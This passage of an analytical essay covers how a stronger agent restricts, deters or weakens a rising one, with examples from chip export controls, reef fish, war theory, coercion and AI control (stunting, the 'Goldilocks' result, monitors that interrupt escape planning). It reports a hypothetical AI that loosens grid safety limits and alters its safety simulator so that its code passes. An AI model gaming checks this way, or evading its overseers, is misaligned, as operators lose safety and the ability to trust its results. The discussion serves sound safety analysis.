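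The United States partly reversed its restrictions in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. This still limited them to a slower tool, since the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff.

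A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. The latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and chips already in a data centre if their use changes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

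Smuggling is the most direct way around the controls. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. The suspicion remains unproven, and the case doesn't show how many chips reach China illegally overall. It does show that a gap in the controls can be slow to close even after officials notice it.

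Part of the reason is that the United States does not act as a single agent. Nvidia earns the 6 units while the country bears the possible loss of 10, so the company has a reason to lobby for access even when $p$ is high. Officials also disagree among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed sources, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

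In 2026, China unexpectedly kept out most H200 chips after the United States allowed their export again. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

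Critics of the controls can treat this as confirmation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. In the tool example's terms, refusal had raised $q$. A buyer that has been cut off once also has reason to prefer a worse supplier that nobody can take away, so it doesn't become dependent again when access is restored.

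But the same events also fit a more favourable view of the controls. Chinese chips sell well in a market where both governments restrict sales by the main rival, so their market share doesn't show how good they are. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Beijing restricted imports even as Chinese companies' demand for computing power was growing. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips abroad if they had all the chips they needed at home, although some may do so to serve foreign customers.

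It is harder to say how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them. The rentals and the suspected smuggling suggest that American chips are still worth a good deal of trouble to get, so the controls have probably delayed China somewhat, but it is unclear whether by a few months or several years. It is plausible but unproven that the controls speed up China's independence, since Beijing might have backed its own chipmakers just as strongly without them. Withholding the best American chips will continue to matter if Chinese chips stay well behind, but if they catch up, the United States will have lost both the sales and the means of control.

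The controls also depend on companies outside the United States and China. Washington can't physically stop a data centre in Malaysia from serving a Chinese customer, so it relies on penalties. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies, and the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The controls block China's access only as long as the operators fear those penalties more than they want the business.

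## How does punishing growth in control work, and when is the threat believed?

A data-centre operator in Malaysia is responding to a threat if it turns away a Chinese customer because it might otherwise lose its supply of American chips. A could hold B back in the same way if B expects to lose more than it gains by growing.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose B could gain $g$ units by secretly farming a field that belongs to A. With probability $d$, A finds out, takes the field back and takes another $L$ units as a punishment. B does best to hold back when its average loss is larger than its average gain:

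$$dL>(1-d)g,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d>\frac{g}{g+L}$$

This is George's condition when B loses nothing just by trying. If the field is worth 10 units and A threatens to take all 20 units B already has, $d$ has to be above 10/30, or one third. If B could keep the 10 units even after A caught it, $d$ would have to be above one half.

B can't lose more than it has, which limits what a threat can do. If B had a chance to take all 80 of A's units, A would need to catch it more than four times in five. A smaller fine also requires better detection. With a fine of 5 units for the field, $d$ has to be above two thirds. (For the same reason, weakening B can make it harder to deter, because it has less left to lose.)

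The probability $d$ is the chance that A notices and then acts. If B thinks A will act on only half of what it notices, A has to notice two thirds of the time to deter B from taking the field. Slow growth gives A more chances to notice. If B needs three years to clear the field and A has a 15% chance of noticing each year, the chance that A notices at some point is about 39%, which is enough to deter B if A is sure to act.

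All these numbers are B's estimates, and A can only influence them indirectly. A punishment, unlike a wall, can't stop B unless B knows about it. A also has to know roughly what B values, because threatening to take B's grain does little if B cares mostly about its horses.

### Would the stronger agent carry out the threat?

Punishing B usually uses up some of A's own resources. Suppose A would have to spend 15 units to drive B off the field, and would lose 10 units a year by leaving B there. If A expects to deal with B for only one more year, it would spend 15 units to save 10, and B will take the field if it can work this out. If A expects to deal with B for two more years, it would spend 15 units to save 20, so B has good reason to believe the threat. In general, A's threat is believable if the later losses it avoids by punishing B are larger than what it spends to punish.

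A's later losses can include losses caused by other agents. If A has nine more tenants like B, all watching, A could lose ten fields by letting B keep the field. But B can also grow in steps too small to be worth punishing. If B takes one unit's worth of land at a time, A would have to look more than 15 years ahead to justify spending 15 units to punish any single step, and after ten steps B has the whole field. A can try to prevent this by drawing a line and treating the first step across it as if it were all ten, but this threat works only if B believes that A would spend 15 units over one unit's worth of land.

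The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that an agent would rather not carry out from what he called warnings. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) illustrates the difference with a kidnapper. Once the family has refused to pay, killing the hostage brings the kidnapper little or nothing, so the kidnapper has to find a way to commit to it beforehand. A warning needs no such commitment, because carrying it out is in the agent's interest when the time comes. Animals probably can't bind themselves in advance, so Cant expects their threats to be mostly warnings.

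Punishment can also benefit the punisher by changing how the other agent behaves afterwards. In the *When Punishment Pays* model, punishing agents that respond by switching to cooperation leaves the punisher better off, and punishment can then spread even when few agents punish at first.

### Fish that keep themselves small

Some of the best evidence that a threat can limit growth comes from coral-reef fish, where growth means body size. Clown anemonefish live in small groups, with a large breeding female at the top, a slightly smaller breeding male, and several smaller fish that do not breed and wait for a place to open above them. Size determines rank, so a fish that outgrew the one above it could take its rank.

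*Strategic growth in social vertebrates* (Buston and Clutton-Brock, 2022) reports that a subordinate fish slows its growth as it approaches 80% of the length of the fish immediately above it in rank. If the higher-ranked fish is 50 millimetres long, the subordinate would slow down near 40. Experiments that changed the sizes of the fish in a group showed the reason: dominants evicted subordinates that were too close to their own size. Eviction is fatal in the wild, according to Mongabay's *When heat waves hit, clownfish shrink to survive, study finds* (2025).

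Marian Wong tested the threat in more detail on a goby that lives in a single species of branching coral. Each coral holds a breeding pair and up to 15 smaller females that do not breed. *The threat of punishment enforces peaceful cooperation and stabilizes queues* (Wong, Buston and colleagues, 2007) reports the main findings, and Wong's doctoral thesis, *The evolution of animal societies* (2007), describes the experiments.

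Wong first checked that the smaller females were queuing. She removed the breeding female from 10 groups and left another 10 intact. In every group that lost its breeding female, the next largest female began courting the male within two days, and six of these groups had eggs within two weeks. None of the non-breeding females in the intact groups courted or bred.

She then measured 420 fish from 54 groups and compared the lengths of neighbours in the queue. The smaller fish was most often 90% to 95% as long as the larger one. When Wong used a computer to assign the same fish to groups at random, the most common ratio was 95% to 100%, so the real groups contained fewer neighbours of nearly equal length than chance would produce.

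Wong also followed 12 groups on the reef for six months. The closer a subordinate was in size to the fish ranked above it, the more slowly it grew, but the dominant fish's growth did not depend on the size gap. In her statistical model, the two grew at the same rate when the subordinate was 0.93 times as long as the dominant, which is 18.6 millimetres for a goby ranked below a 20-millimetre neighbour.

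To find out what happens above this ratio, Wong staged 56 contests, each between two unfamiliar females in a coral new to both. She chose pairs in which the smaller fish was about 85%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the larger one's length. The smaller fish never evicted the larger one at 85% or 90%, but sometimes did at 95% and 100%, where its own risk of eviction was also about twice as high as at the lower ratios. At 95%, the larger fish was much more likely to win.

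The dominant's threat is therefore a warning in Schelling's sense. A dominant that tolerates a subordinate of nearly its own size may lose its place, so it gains from evicting the subordinate even if no other fish learns from it. Eviction is dangerous for the subordinate because predators catch many gobies that leave their coral. When Wong offered subordinates another coral, they rarely moved if it was more than a metre away.

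A simpler explanation for the size gaps is that dominants eat most of the food. Wong tested this with 28 groups of five fish. She gave the subordinates extra food in seven groups, removed the breeding female from another seven, did both in seven and did neither in the last seven. Extra food and removing the female each made the subordinates grow faster, and the two effects added up. Hunger is therefore part of the explanation, and if dominants take the best food, as happens in other reef fish, they are also restricting access to food.

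In her last experiment, Wong fed only the fourth-ranked fish. She arranged 14 groups so that this fish was 92% of the length of the one above it, just under the threshold. In seven of the groups, she gave it as much food as it would eat. After three weeks, three of the seven fed fish had grown to an average of about 95% of the length of the fish above them, and all three had been evicted. The other four had not grown and were still in their groups. Two of them clearly lost interest in food after eight to ten days and ignored most of the pellets that fell beside them, even when the fish above did not interfere.

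The evidence for this behaviour comes from very few animals, and Wong thought there were too few groups for a statistical test. Later accounts are more confident. Cant writes that subordinates stop feeding as they approach the threshold, and *Stress, Subordination, and Anomalies of Feeding Across the Tree of Life* reports that about half of the fed fish soon stopped eating the extra food. The evidence for restrained growth is much stronger, because it comes from the 54 groups and the six months on the reef as well as the feeding experiment. It seems safe to conclude that subordinates limit their growth near the threshold, and some probably do so by eating less.

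Restraint in growth also seems to depend on having an established superior. In *Competitive growth in a social fish*, Reed, Branconi and colleagues found that young clown anemonefish paired with rivals of the same size grew faster than fish kept alone. Buston and Clutton-Brock describe the same response in meerkats, which grow faster when researchers make a younger rival grow. An agent that is already ahead can threaten the one behind it, but two equals have more reason to try to outgrow each other.

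### When the same threat fails

Dominant female banded mongooses also evict subordinates to limit how many females breed. But Cant found no sign that subordinate females hold back from breeding to avoid eviction. He explains this difference from the fish with three features of a threat, which he calls impact, accuracy and perception.

Impact is what the punished animal stands to lose, which is $L$ in the deterrence condition. An evicted goby probably dies. $L$ is much smaller for a mongoose, because she can often return after eviction, and if pregnant can regain her place by aborting her litter. Cant adds that a fish can hardly "un-grow" once it has passed the threshold, so it has to approach carefully. However, Mongabay reports that clownfish can shrink during heat waves, and that they survive better if they shrink together with their breeding partner.

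Accuracy means that the punishment falls on the right animal. A dominant goby only has to compare itself with the next fish in line, whereas mongooses sometimes evict females that have not bred at all. Such mistakes weaken a threat because obedience no longer guarantees safety. Suppose A punishes B with probability $f$ even when B has not grown. B now compares two risky options, and it holds back when

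$$(d-f)L>(1-d)g$$

If $g$ is 10 and $L$ is 20, a 10% chance of mistaken punishment raises the detection rate A needs from one third to 40%. A 20% chance raises it to about 47%. If A punishes B equally often whether or not B has grown, B has no reason to hold back.

The size gap can also matter for other kinds of punishment. *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection* reports an experiment on anemonefish that failed to help their group. Dominant clown anemonefish punished unhelpful subordinates only when they were close to the dominant's size. In a related species with looser size rankings, dominants punished them whatever the size gap.

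Perception is what each side knows about the threat. The punisher has reason to exaggerate its willingness to act, so a signal is more convincing if the punisher must give something up to send it, as it may with a display of aggression. An agent can also gain from not noticing a threat. Cant gives the example of dominant wasps that rarely leave the nest. A subordinate might threaten to leave because it could do better elsewhere, but a dominant that knows nothing about conditions elsewhere may not respond.

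### Agents built to punish

Unlike a goby, a designer of artificial agents can make the threat believable by building an agent that has no choice but to punish. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a warehouse shared by robots from different designers. The rules require every robot to return the tools it uses. A new designer programs its robot to leave tools lying around, which saves that robot time but delays all the others.

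The original designer controls only some of the robots. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose making some of the robots under the designer's control into punishers, which watch for violations or receive reports of them, and then act to make the violator do as badly as possible. Because this behaviour is fixed and everyone knows about it, the threat can be believed even if the punisher gains nothing from punishing.

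They work out how many punishers the designer needs in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If both follow the rules, each gets 2. A cheat gets 10 against an ordinary rule-follower and −5 against a punisher. Compared with following the rules, cheating therefore gains a robot 8 against an ordinary rule-follower and loses it 7 against a punisher. If meetings are random and cheats gain nothing from meeting each other, cheating leaves a robot worse off when the ratio of punishers to ordinary rule-followers is above 8 to 7.

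This is the deterrence condition with $g=8$, $L=7$ and the share of punishers as $d$. More than eight in every fifteen of the other robots have to be punishers. With a heavier punishment, fewer would be needed. If a cheat lost 72 instead of 7 on meeting a punisher, just over one in ten would be enough. When several sets of rules would work equally well overall, the designer can also choose one that leaves less to gain from cheating.

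Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the other robots maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. Such a robot works out that it won't gain by cheating, so it never cheats and the punishers never act. This outcome depends heavily on the assumption, because a robot that miscalculates will cheat anyway, and one that only needs to reach a fixed threshold may respond to different incentives.

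Brafman and Tennenholtz also study a learner, the other main type of agent in game theory, which works by trial and error and does not know the payoffs in advance. A threat has no effect on this learner until it has been punished, so the controlled agent has to act as a teacher. Teaching does not always work: in one of their examples, the learner gets at least 5 from the unwanted action whatever the teacher does, and at most 3 from the wanted one. Likewise, no threat from A will stop B from growing if B would be better off growing under A's harshest punishment than not growing and getting A's best reward.

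### Why a rising agent's promise may not be enough

If B is about to become much stronger, A may prefer to attack first rather than wait for B to do something and then punish it, even if B sincerely wants peace. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Once B is strong, it can get more by fighting than it gets now, and nothing will hold it to a promise it made when it was weak. Both sides can foresee this, and both would be better off if B could bind itself to keep its promise.

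A simplified version of Powell's condition needs only two years. A and B have 100 units to divide in each. A fight would settle the division from then on and would cost each side 5 units. If A attacks this year, it can expect 80 units in both years, or 155 after the cost of fighting. Suppose B will be able to win $x$ units by fighting next year. It will then accept nothing below $x-5$. No peaceful division can satisfy both if

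$$155+(x-5)>200$$

or in other words if $x$ is above 50. Suppose $x$ is 60. B could hand over all 100 units this year, but it would still insist on at least 55 next year. That leaves A with at most 145, so A does better to attack.

Smaller growth can also give A reason to attack if its effects last. If the division matters for five years after B's growth instead of one, A has reason to attack as soon as it expects $x$ to be above 26, because B has only this year's 100 units to compensate A for five years of weaker bargaining. Fast growth is more dangerous than slow growth for the same reason. If B grew a little each year, it could compensate A a little each year. Peace may also be possible if B visibly gives up the source of its growth, or if a third party can enforce the promise.

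Powell's condition takes B's growth as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states usually choose to build up their strength, for example by starting a weapons programme, and this changes the result. Suppose A is certain to see B's programme, and the programme would be worse for A than attacking. B knows that starting it means war, so B doesn't start it and A has no reason to attack. If attacking would be worse for A than the programme, B goes ahead and A tolerates it.

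War becomes likely when A can't tell whether B is building. B could gain by building in secret if A never attacked without proof, but A would attack on suspicion if B was sure to build. Neither can therefore act predictably, so B sometimes builds and A sometimes attacks when B has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the United States had cited as a reason for war. The United States had other motives too, so the case illustrates the argument but is a weak test of it. The argument explains why A might punish an innocent B even if A reasons correctly, and why B can benefit from allowing inspections.

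### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and a state that got it first might be able to dominate all the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

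MAIM is closer to the two gunslingers than to domination, because each side can stop the other. Its purpose is to keep any state from becoming dominant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a rough version already exists by default, because training the most advanced systems takes large, conspicuous facilities. They want governments to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects count as destabilising, setting out a clear escalation ladder and using AI to help with inspections.

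The deterrence condition suggests a difficulty with the comparison to nuclear weapons. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose almost everything, but a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses mainly the project. Suppose the project cost 10 units and would have brought in 80. Rivals would have to detect and stop such projects about nine times in ten to make them a bad bet. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because the saboteur loses less by carrying it out, but sabotage also does less to discourage another attempt. In Snyder's terms it is closer to denial than to punishment, so much depends on whether it would work.

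In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that sabotaging a rival's AI project would reliably work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a well-resourced effort could delay a project by at least some months. Mowshowitz isn't sure of even that, and asks what a few months' delay would achieve. Human saboteurs may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and cyberattacks may become harder once the targets take defence seriously. Rivals could repeat the sabotage or use the months to negotiate, but each attempt would also teach the target how to protect itself better.

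Detection may also become harder. Developers currently do little to hide their largest data centres, but a state could scatter its computing across smaller sites if it was willing to lose some efficiency. It is also unclear what rivals should look for, because nobody has agreed where ordinary AI development ends and a bid for superintelligence begins, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. The proposed inspections and definitions are meant to deal with this, and Mowshowitz accepts that they would improve the odds, but he points out that the rewards for secretly breaking such an agreement would be immense.

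A missile strike on a data centre could start a full-scale war between nuclear powers, so a government has reason to hesitate before ordering one, and its rival has reason to expect that hesitation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states have many options short of missiles, some of them hard to trace. Mowshowitz agrees that a successful strike need not lead to war. But an untraceable attack is a poor warning, because the victim may think it was an accident or blame somebody else.

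Governments also have to believe the threat before there is anything to strike. Each must think that superintelligence is possible, that its rivals think so too, and that they would risk a war to prevent it. Mowshowitz notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, even though the danger was far easier to recognise than that of superintelligence. A government might also prefer to believe that a rival's project was nothing special.

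These objections make it doubtful that MAIM already holds by default. They are weaker objections to trying to build it, which Mowshowitz also thinks is worth preparing for, though he says it would be difficult. If Debs and Monteiro are right, inspections are the most valuable part of the proposal, because better information would make secret projects and mistaken attacks less likely. However, a state that expects to win the race has the least reason to allow inspections.

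## How does weakening an agent differ from restricting or punishing it?

A weakens B by reducing what B can do with any given access, whether or not B has misbehaved. Restricting B or threatening to punish it leaves B's abilities unchanged. Suppose B could grow richer by carting grain to the town across the river. A would restrict B by closing the bridge, punish B by burning its barn after a sale, and weaken B by taking its horse. Without the horse, B could still cross the bridge without fear of punishment, but only with as much grain as it can carry on its back.

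Weakening B works even on routes A doesn't know about, because without a horse B can't carry much grain over a hidden ford either. A also doesn't have to catch B or convince it of anything. But the horse pulled B's plough too, so B gets worse at work that A may have wanted.

A can weaken B by taking its resources, limiting how fast or how well it thinks, worsening its alternatives to submission, or separating it from possible allies. (Some rulers simply choose less able subordinates.)

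### Taking resources can undercut a threat

Under the deterrence condition, A's threat to take all of B's 20 units keeps B off a field worth 10 if the chance of being caught is above one third. Suppose A instead takes 10 of the 20 units in advance, as a precaution. The field is still worth 10, but B now has only 10 to lose, so the chance of being caught has to be above one half. If B had nothing left, no threat of confiscation would deter it.

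Weakening helps deterrence if it reduces what B could gain instead. Without its plough, B might get only 5 units from the field.

| What A takes | B could gain | B could lose | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Half of B's stores | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| B's plough | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 33% |

If A relies on threats, it should therefore take the things that help B grow and leave the things B would hate to lose. These are often the same things. A horse, for example, may be both B's best tool and its most valuable possession. A's reputation can also weaken its threats before it has taken anything, because if B expects to lose some of its possessions next year however well it behaves, it has less to lose by disobeying today.

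### Making refusal worse

An agent with nothing left to confiscate can still suffer, and employers have used this against workers for much of history. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) modelled an employer who pays to worsen a worker's alternative to the job. They call this spending "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers.

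The employer buys guns and offers a worker a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets the value of their best alternative minus the harm the guns do. A worker who accepts then decides how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely. The employer can't set the effort directly and can't fine a worker who owns nothing.

Suppose A employs B, which could get 20 units elsewhere, and B's work succeeds half the time. A hires guards who would leave B 5 units worse off if it quit, so B will accept a job worth only 15. A can then pay B 5 units less after a success and punish it by 5 units more after a failure. B still has the same reason to work hard, because the gap between what it gets for success and for failure hasn't changed.

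B is 5 units worse off, but A saves only 2.5 units on average, because it pays wages only half the time. The other 2.5 units are extra punishment, which benefits nobody. If the guards cost 1.25 units, A gains 1.25 and the two together lose 3.75. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that this kind of coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, even when effort changes in response. If coercion is cheap enough, workers also work harder than the extra output is worth.

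Guards are worth more to an employer whose workers succeed more often. If B succeeded 80% of the time, the same guards would save A 4 units instead of 2.5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore found that effort and coercion rise together, and that a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. In their model, coercion raises effort but is still wasteful. This gives another explanation for the high productivity that the historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported among slaves in the American South, which they took as a sign that slavery might have been efficient.

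In the model, if B's alternative improves from 20 units to 25, A buys fewer guns rather than buying more to offset the improvement. B is now more expensive to motivate, so A settles for less effort. B then succeeds less often, so the guns save A less in wages. A better alternative therefore helps B both directly and by reducing coercion. Conversely, anyone who worsens B's alternative gives A a reason to coerce B more, and other employers can do this without meaning to. If a runaway has an even chance of ending up with another coercive employer, B's alternative falls by the full harm that an average employer's guns do.

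These results hold only if employers don't have to compete for the workers they coerce and the work is productive enough to be worth coercing people to do. They also require that A cannot observe B's effort and that B lacks wealth. If A could dictate B's effort, or fine B without limit, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on B's alternatives.

The model may help explain why depopulation had opposite effects in Western and Eastern Europe. After the Black Death, labour was scarce in the West and serfdom declined, but in the East later falls in population came with more forced labour. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also gives workers better alternatives, which discourages coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the alternatives improved more in the West, whereas the East had few strong towns to run away to and a large Western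 market for its grain. That fits the history, but they didn't measure either effect, so it is an untested interpretation.

Coercion also changes what B chooses to learn. A coerces B more when B has skills that are useful to A, and less when B has skills it could use elsewhere. In the model, coerced workers therefore learn too little of what their employer needs and too much of what would help them leave. They may even gain from sabotaging the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could be why slavery was common in work that needed effort and rarer in work that needed skill and care. Coercing B may make it less useful to A and better prepared to escape.

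### Dividing potential allies

B's alternatives also depend on who would help it. A may be stronger than either B or B's neighbour C but weaker than the two together. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, modelled how a ruler can survive in this position while exploiting everybody. The groups in society can remove the ruler only by cooperating. If one group proposes this, the ruler taxes that group heavily and gives the proceeds to the group whose support the ruler needs.

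Suppose B and C each harvest 30 units a year and A takes 10 from each, leaving them 20 each. If both refuse to obey, A loses power and each keeps its whole harvest from then on. B proposes this to C. A replies that it will seize B's 30 units, give them to C, and take no tax from C this year.

C can then have 60 units this year by siding with A, or 30 by siding with B. But if A survives, C will go back to losing 10 units a year. If C looks only two years beyond this one, it gains 30 units now and loses 20 later, so it sides with A. B foresees that it would lose its harvest for nothing, so it never makes the proposal. A keeps taking 10 units from each without ever paying the bribe. The threat is believable because A would rather give up a year's income than its position.

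If C also considers the five years after this one, it stands to lose 50 units over that time, and B's harvest isn't enough to buy it off. A would have to cut the tax to 6 units or find the money elsewhere. With 40 units from a mine, A could offer C a gain of 70 and raise the tax to almost 14. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise found that this kind of rule is more likely when foreign aid or natural resources give the ruler money for bribes, and when the opposition is short-sighted. It is also more likely when the economy is unproductive, because poor groups have less to gain from removing the ruler and are cheaper to buy off.

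Divide and rule combines weakening with punishment. A threatens to punish B if B makes the proposal, but B is weakened all the time, because it can't count on C even when neither has done anything A would punish. The strategy works only where institutions are weak. If B and C could bind themselves in advance to refuse any bribe, A couldn't use one against the other.

### Stunting

One agent can weaken another by limiting how well it thinks, rather than by taking its possessions or allies. Nick Bostrom called this stunting in *Superintelligence*, where he lists it alongside boxing as a way to control an AI system. A developer could run the system on slow hardware or give it little memory. A system that runs a hundred times more slowly takes 100 days to do a day's work, which gives people time to check it. But stunting is hard to get right, because a system stunted too little might find a way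 to make itself more intelligent, while too much stunting would reduce it to ordinary software.

Slowing a whole mind is easier than removing one ability from it. A sedative makes a person worse at almost everything, but no drug removes only the ability to lie. An AI system's abilities may be similarly hard to separate. For example, the skill that lets it find a flaw in a company's software would also help it attack that software.

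### The Goldilocks result

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put Bostrom's dilemma into mathematical form in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can only give the agent an approximate version of them, called a proxy. The agent then learns how its environment works and does whatever scores best on the proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designer can't change it later.

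Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two ignorant ones. One knows nothing about either the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot like this would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The other understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it might rearrange everything people care about to reach it. The researchers call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels of performance.

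Their first theorem concerns an agent of unlimited skill. To keep such an agent above the safety threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

$$\frac{1}{p}\times D$$

Here $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one exact outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. The proxy has to identify a long list of alternative safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

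If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With $p$ at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, roughly the length of a short novel in plain text. With $p$ at one in a trillion, it needs a million times as much. Unless $p$ is tiny or $D$ is huge, the theorem doesn't show that a safe goal is impractical to write. Marklund and colleagues argue that such values are realistic. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They estimate that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

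The proof also assumes that the designer's preferences about one outcome reveal nothing about any other. This is plainly false of people, since someone who hates one kind of blackout will hate most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good or bad. They argue that this barely reduces the information needed, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally easy to reach. In practice, reaching any member of a large group is usually easier than reaching one exact outcome, so generalising could help much more than they suggest. They leave a fuller treatment to later work.

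The other main theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent whose skill is limited by subtracting points when it behaves differently from the ignorant but harmless agent. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some degree of limitation make the agent do better than the harmless one. The theorem requires only a finite number of plans and outcomes, and some chance that the best plans available to an ignorant agent differ in how well they actually turn out.

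A simpler, invented example shows why the middle can be best. Suppose B has 1,001 possible plans. For A, 500 are worth 60 units each, 500 are worth 40 each, and one is a disaster worth nothing. The proxy correctly ranks the good plans above the poor ones, but it ranks the disaster highest. B looks at a random sample of plans and carries out the one the proxy ranks highest.

A weak B that can look at only one plan can't tell good plans from poor ones, so A gets about 50 units on average. If B looks at five, it almost always finds a good plan and rarely finds the disaster, so A gets about 59. If B looks at 500, it finds the disaster half the time, and A's average falls to 30. A very strong B that looks at all of them is sure to find the flaw in its instructions, so A gets nothing.

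Marklund and colleagues describe such a flaw in an AI system that maintains an electricity grid. The operator rewards it for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A less capable system might only have fixed ordinary faults.

The Goldilocks theorem shows that a good level of limitation exists, but it does not show how to find it or guarantee a large improvement. Trial and error could mislead A. If B looked at 100 of the 1,001 plans, about nine runs in ten would go perfectly, and A might conclude that B could safely be stronger.

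Developers already use milder versions of this limit when they keep a model close to its original behaviour during further training, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues accept that weakening also limits how valuable a system can be. They suggest that designers could instead keep correcting the goal as they see what the agent does, an approach their theorems don't cover. They also note that many AI systems stop learning before release and don't explicitly pursue a goal in use, so the first theorem may not apply to them.

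### Close management

Controls meant to block a few of B's actions may weaken B much more than A intends. Suppose A wants to stop B from planning an escape, so it has an overseer interrupt B whenever its work seems related to escaping. The overseer will also stop much harmless work, because useful plans often involve maps, money and other people. If it wrongly stops B at one step in twenty, B will finish a twenty-step task without interruption only about 36% of the time.

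Interruptions could do further damage by making B's methods unreliable. An agent that can't count on finishing a line of thought has less reason to develop methods that depend on finishing one. On this view, managers do better to choose agents whose values make them cooperative and then leave them alone. This is similar to the common advice against micromanaging employees.

This argument is an informal observation without measurements to support it. It is plausible for long, open-ended work, where one interruption can ruin a lot of work, but less so for short, repetitive tasks. It also assumes that A can recognise a trustworthy agent, which may be harder than watching an untrustworthy one. But if the argument is right, a rival that manages its agents less closely will get more out of them, and A will be under pressure to loosen its own controls.

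## Why might a satisficer be easier to dominate than an optimiser?

A could safely use looser controls if B did not want to grow. This might be the case if B is a satisficer with a threshold of 20 units, because A is already willing to leave B that much.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. *Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) explains that Simon's decision-maker judges how good a result it can reasonably expect, and stops searching once it finds one that good. In an example Simon used with James March, a person searching a haystack for needles can stop at the first one sharp enough to sew with.

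Stirling and colleagues complain that the threshold is arbitrary. If it is too low, the agent settles for less than it could easily have had, and if it is too high, no option will satisfy it. They would instead call an option good enough if its benefits at least cover its costs and no other option offers more benefit without costing more. But an agent like that has no fixed threshold and could accept any growth whose benefits covered its costs, so leaving it 20 units wouldn't stop it from trying to grow.

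### Three kinds of satisficer

Even with a fixed threshold, "satisficer" can mean at least three kinds of agent. They can all be content with 20 units, but they behave very differently with 15.

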